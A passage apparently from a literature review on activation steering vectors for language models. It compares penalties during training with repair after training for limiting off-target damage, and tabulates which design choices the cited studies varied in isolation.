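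Preventing off-target damage during training and repairing it afterward both require prompts on which the model should behave as before. Training with a penalty can start from any point, so it doesn't need an existing vector. Repair is convenient when someone discovers the damage late, and it can use the finished vector's output as its target, but it may then preserve flaws in that vector that none of the repair prompts reveal. For example, CAST protects refusals, but nothing in its loss protects arithmetic.

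None of these studies compared a vector trained with a penalty to an unpenalised vector repaired after training, for the same behaviour and at equal steering effect. The evidence for repair is stronger on safety, where CAST worked on three models, but the evidence for penalties covers more kinds of damage. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues reduced side effects on four general benchmarks by tuning the KL weight.

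The next table separates choices that a study varied alone, apart from retuning, from those that changed together with something else.

| Choice | Comparison | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering factor | Yang and colleagues, most methods | Nothing |
| Weight of the KL penalty | Wollschläger and colleagues, one model | Nothing |
| Limits on effect and false refusals | Li and Kasneci, one model and behaviour | Nothing |
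| One layer or all layers | Yang and colleagues, gated steering | The factor, chosen separately |
| All tokens or a few prompt tokens | Bao and colleagues | Learning rates and starting factors |
| Cross-entropy or preference loss | Bao and colleagues | Learning rates and starting factors |
| Protection term in training | Yu and colleagues, OPIUM against target-only | The target loss |
| L1 penalty | Yang and colleagues, ReFT-r1 against cross-entropy | A concept-detection objective |
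| Training or no training | Yang and colleagues | Loss, data use and form of the intervention |

Even the cleaner comparisons in the table rarely match the methods exactly on intended effect. In the arithmetic test, for instance, prompt-only and full-sequence steering had the same concept grade only on Qwen. The table leaves out caps on the vector's length during training because none of these comparisons measured damage at equal effect for the same vector trained with and without a cap.
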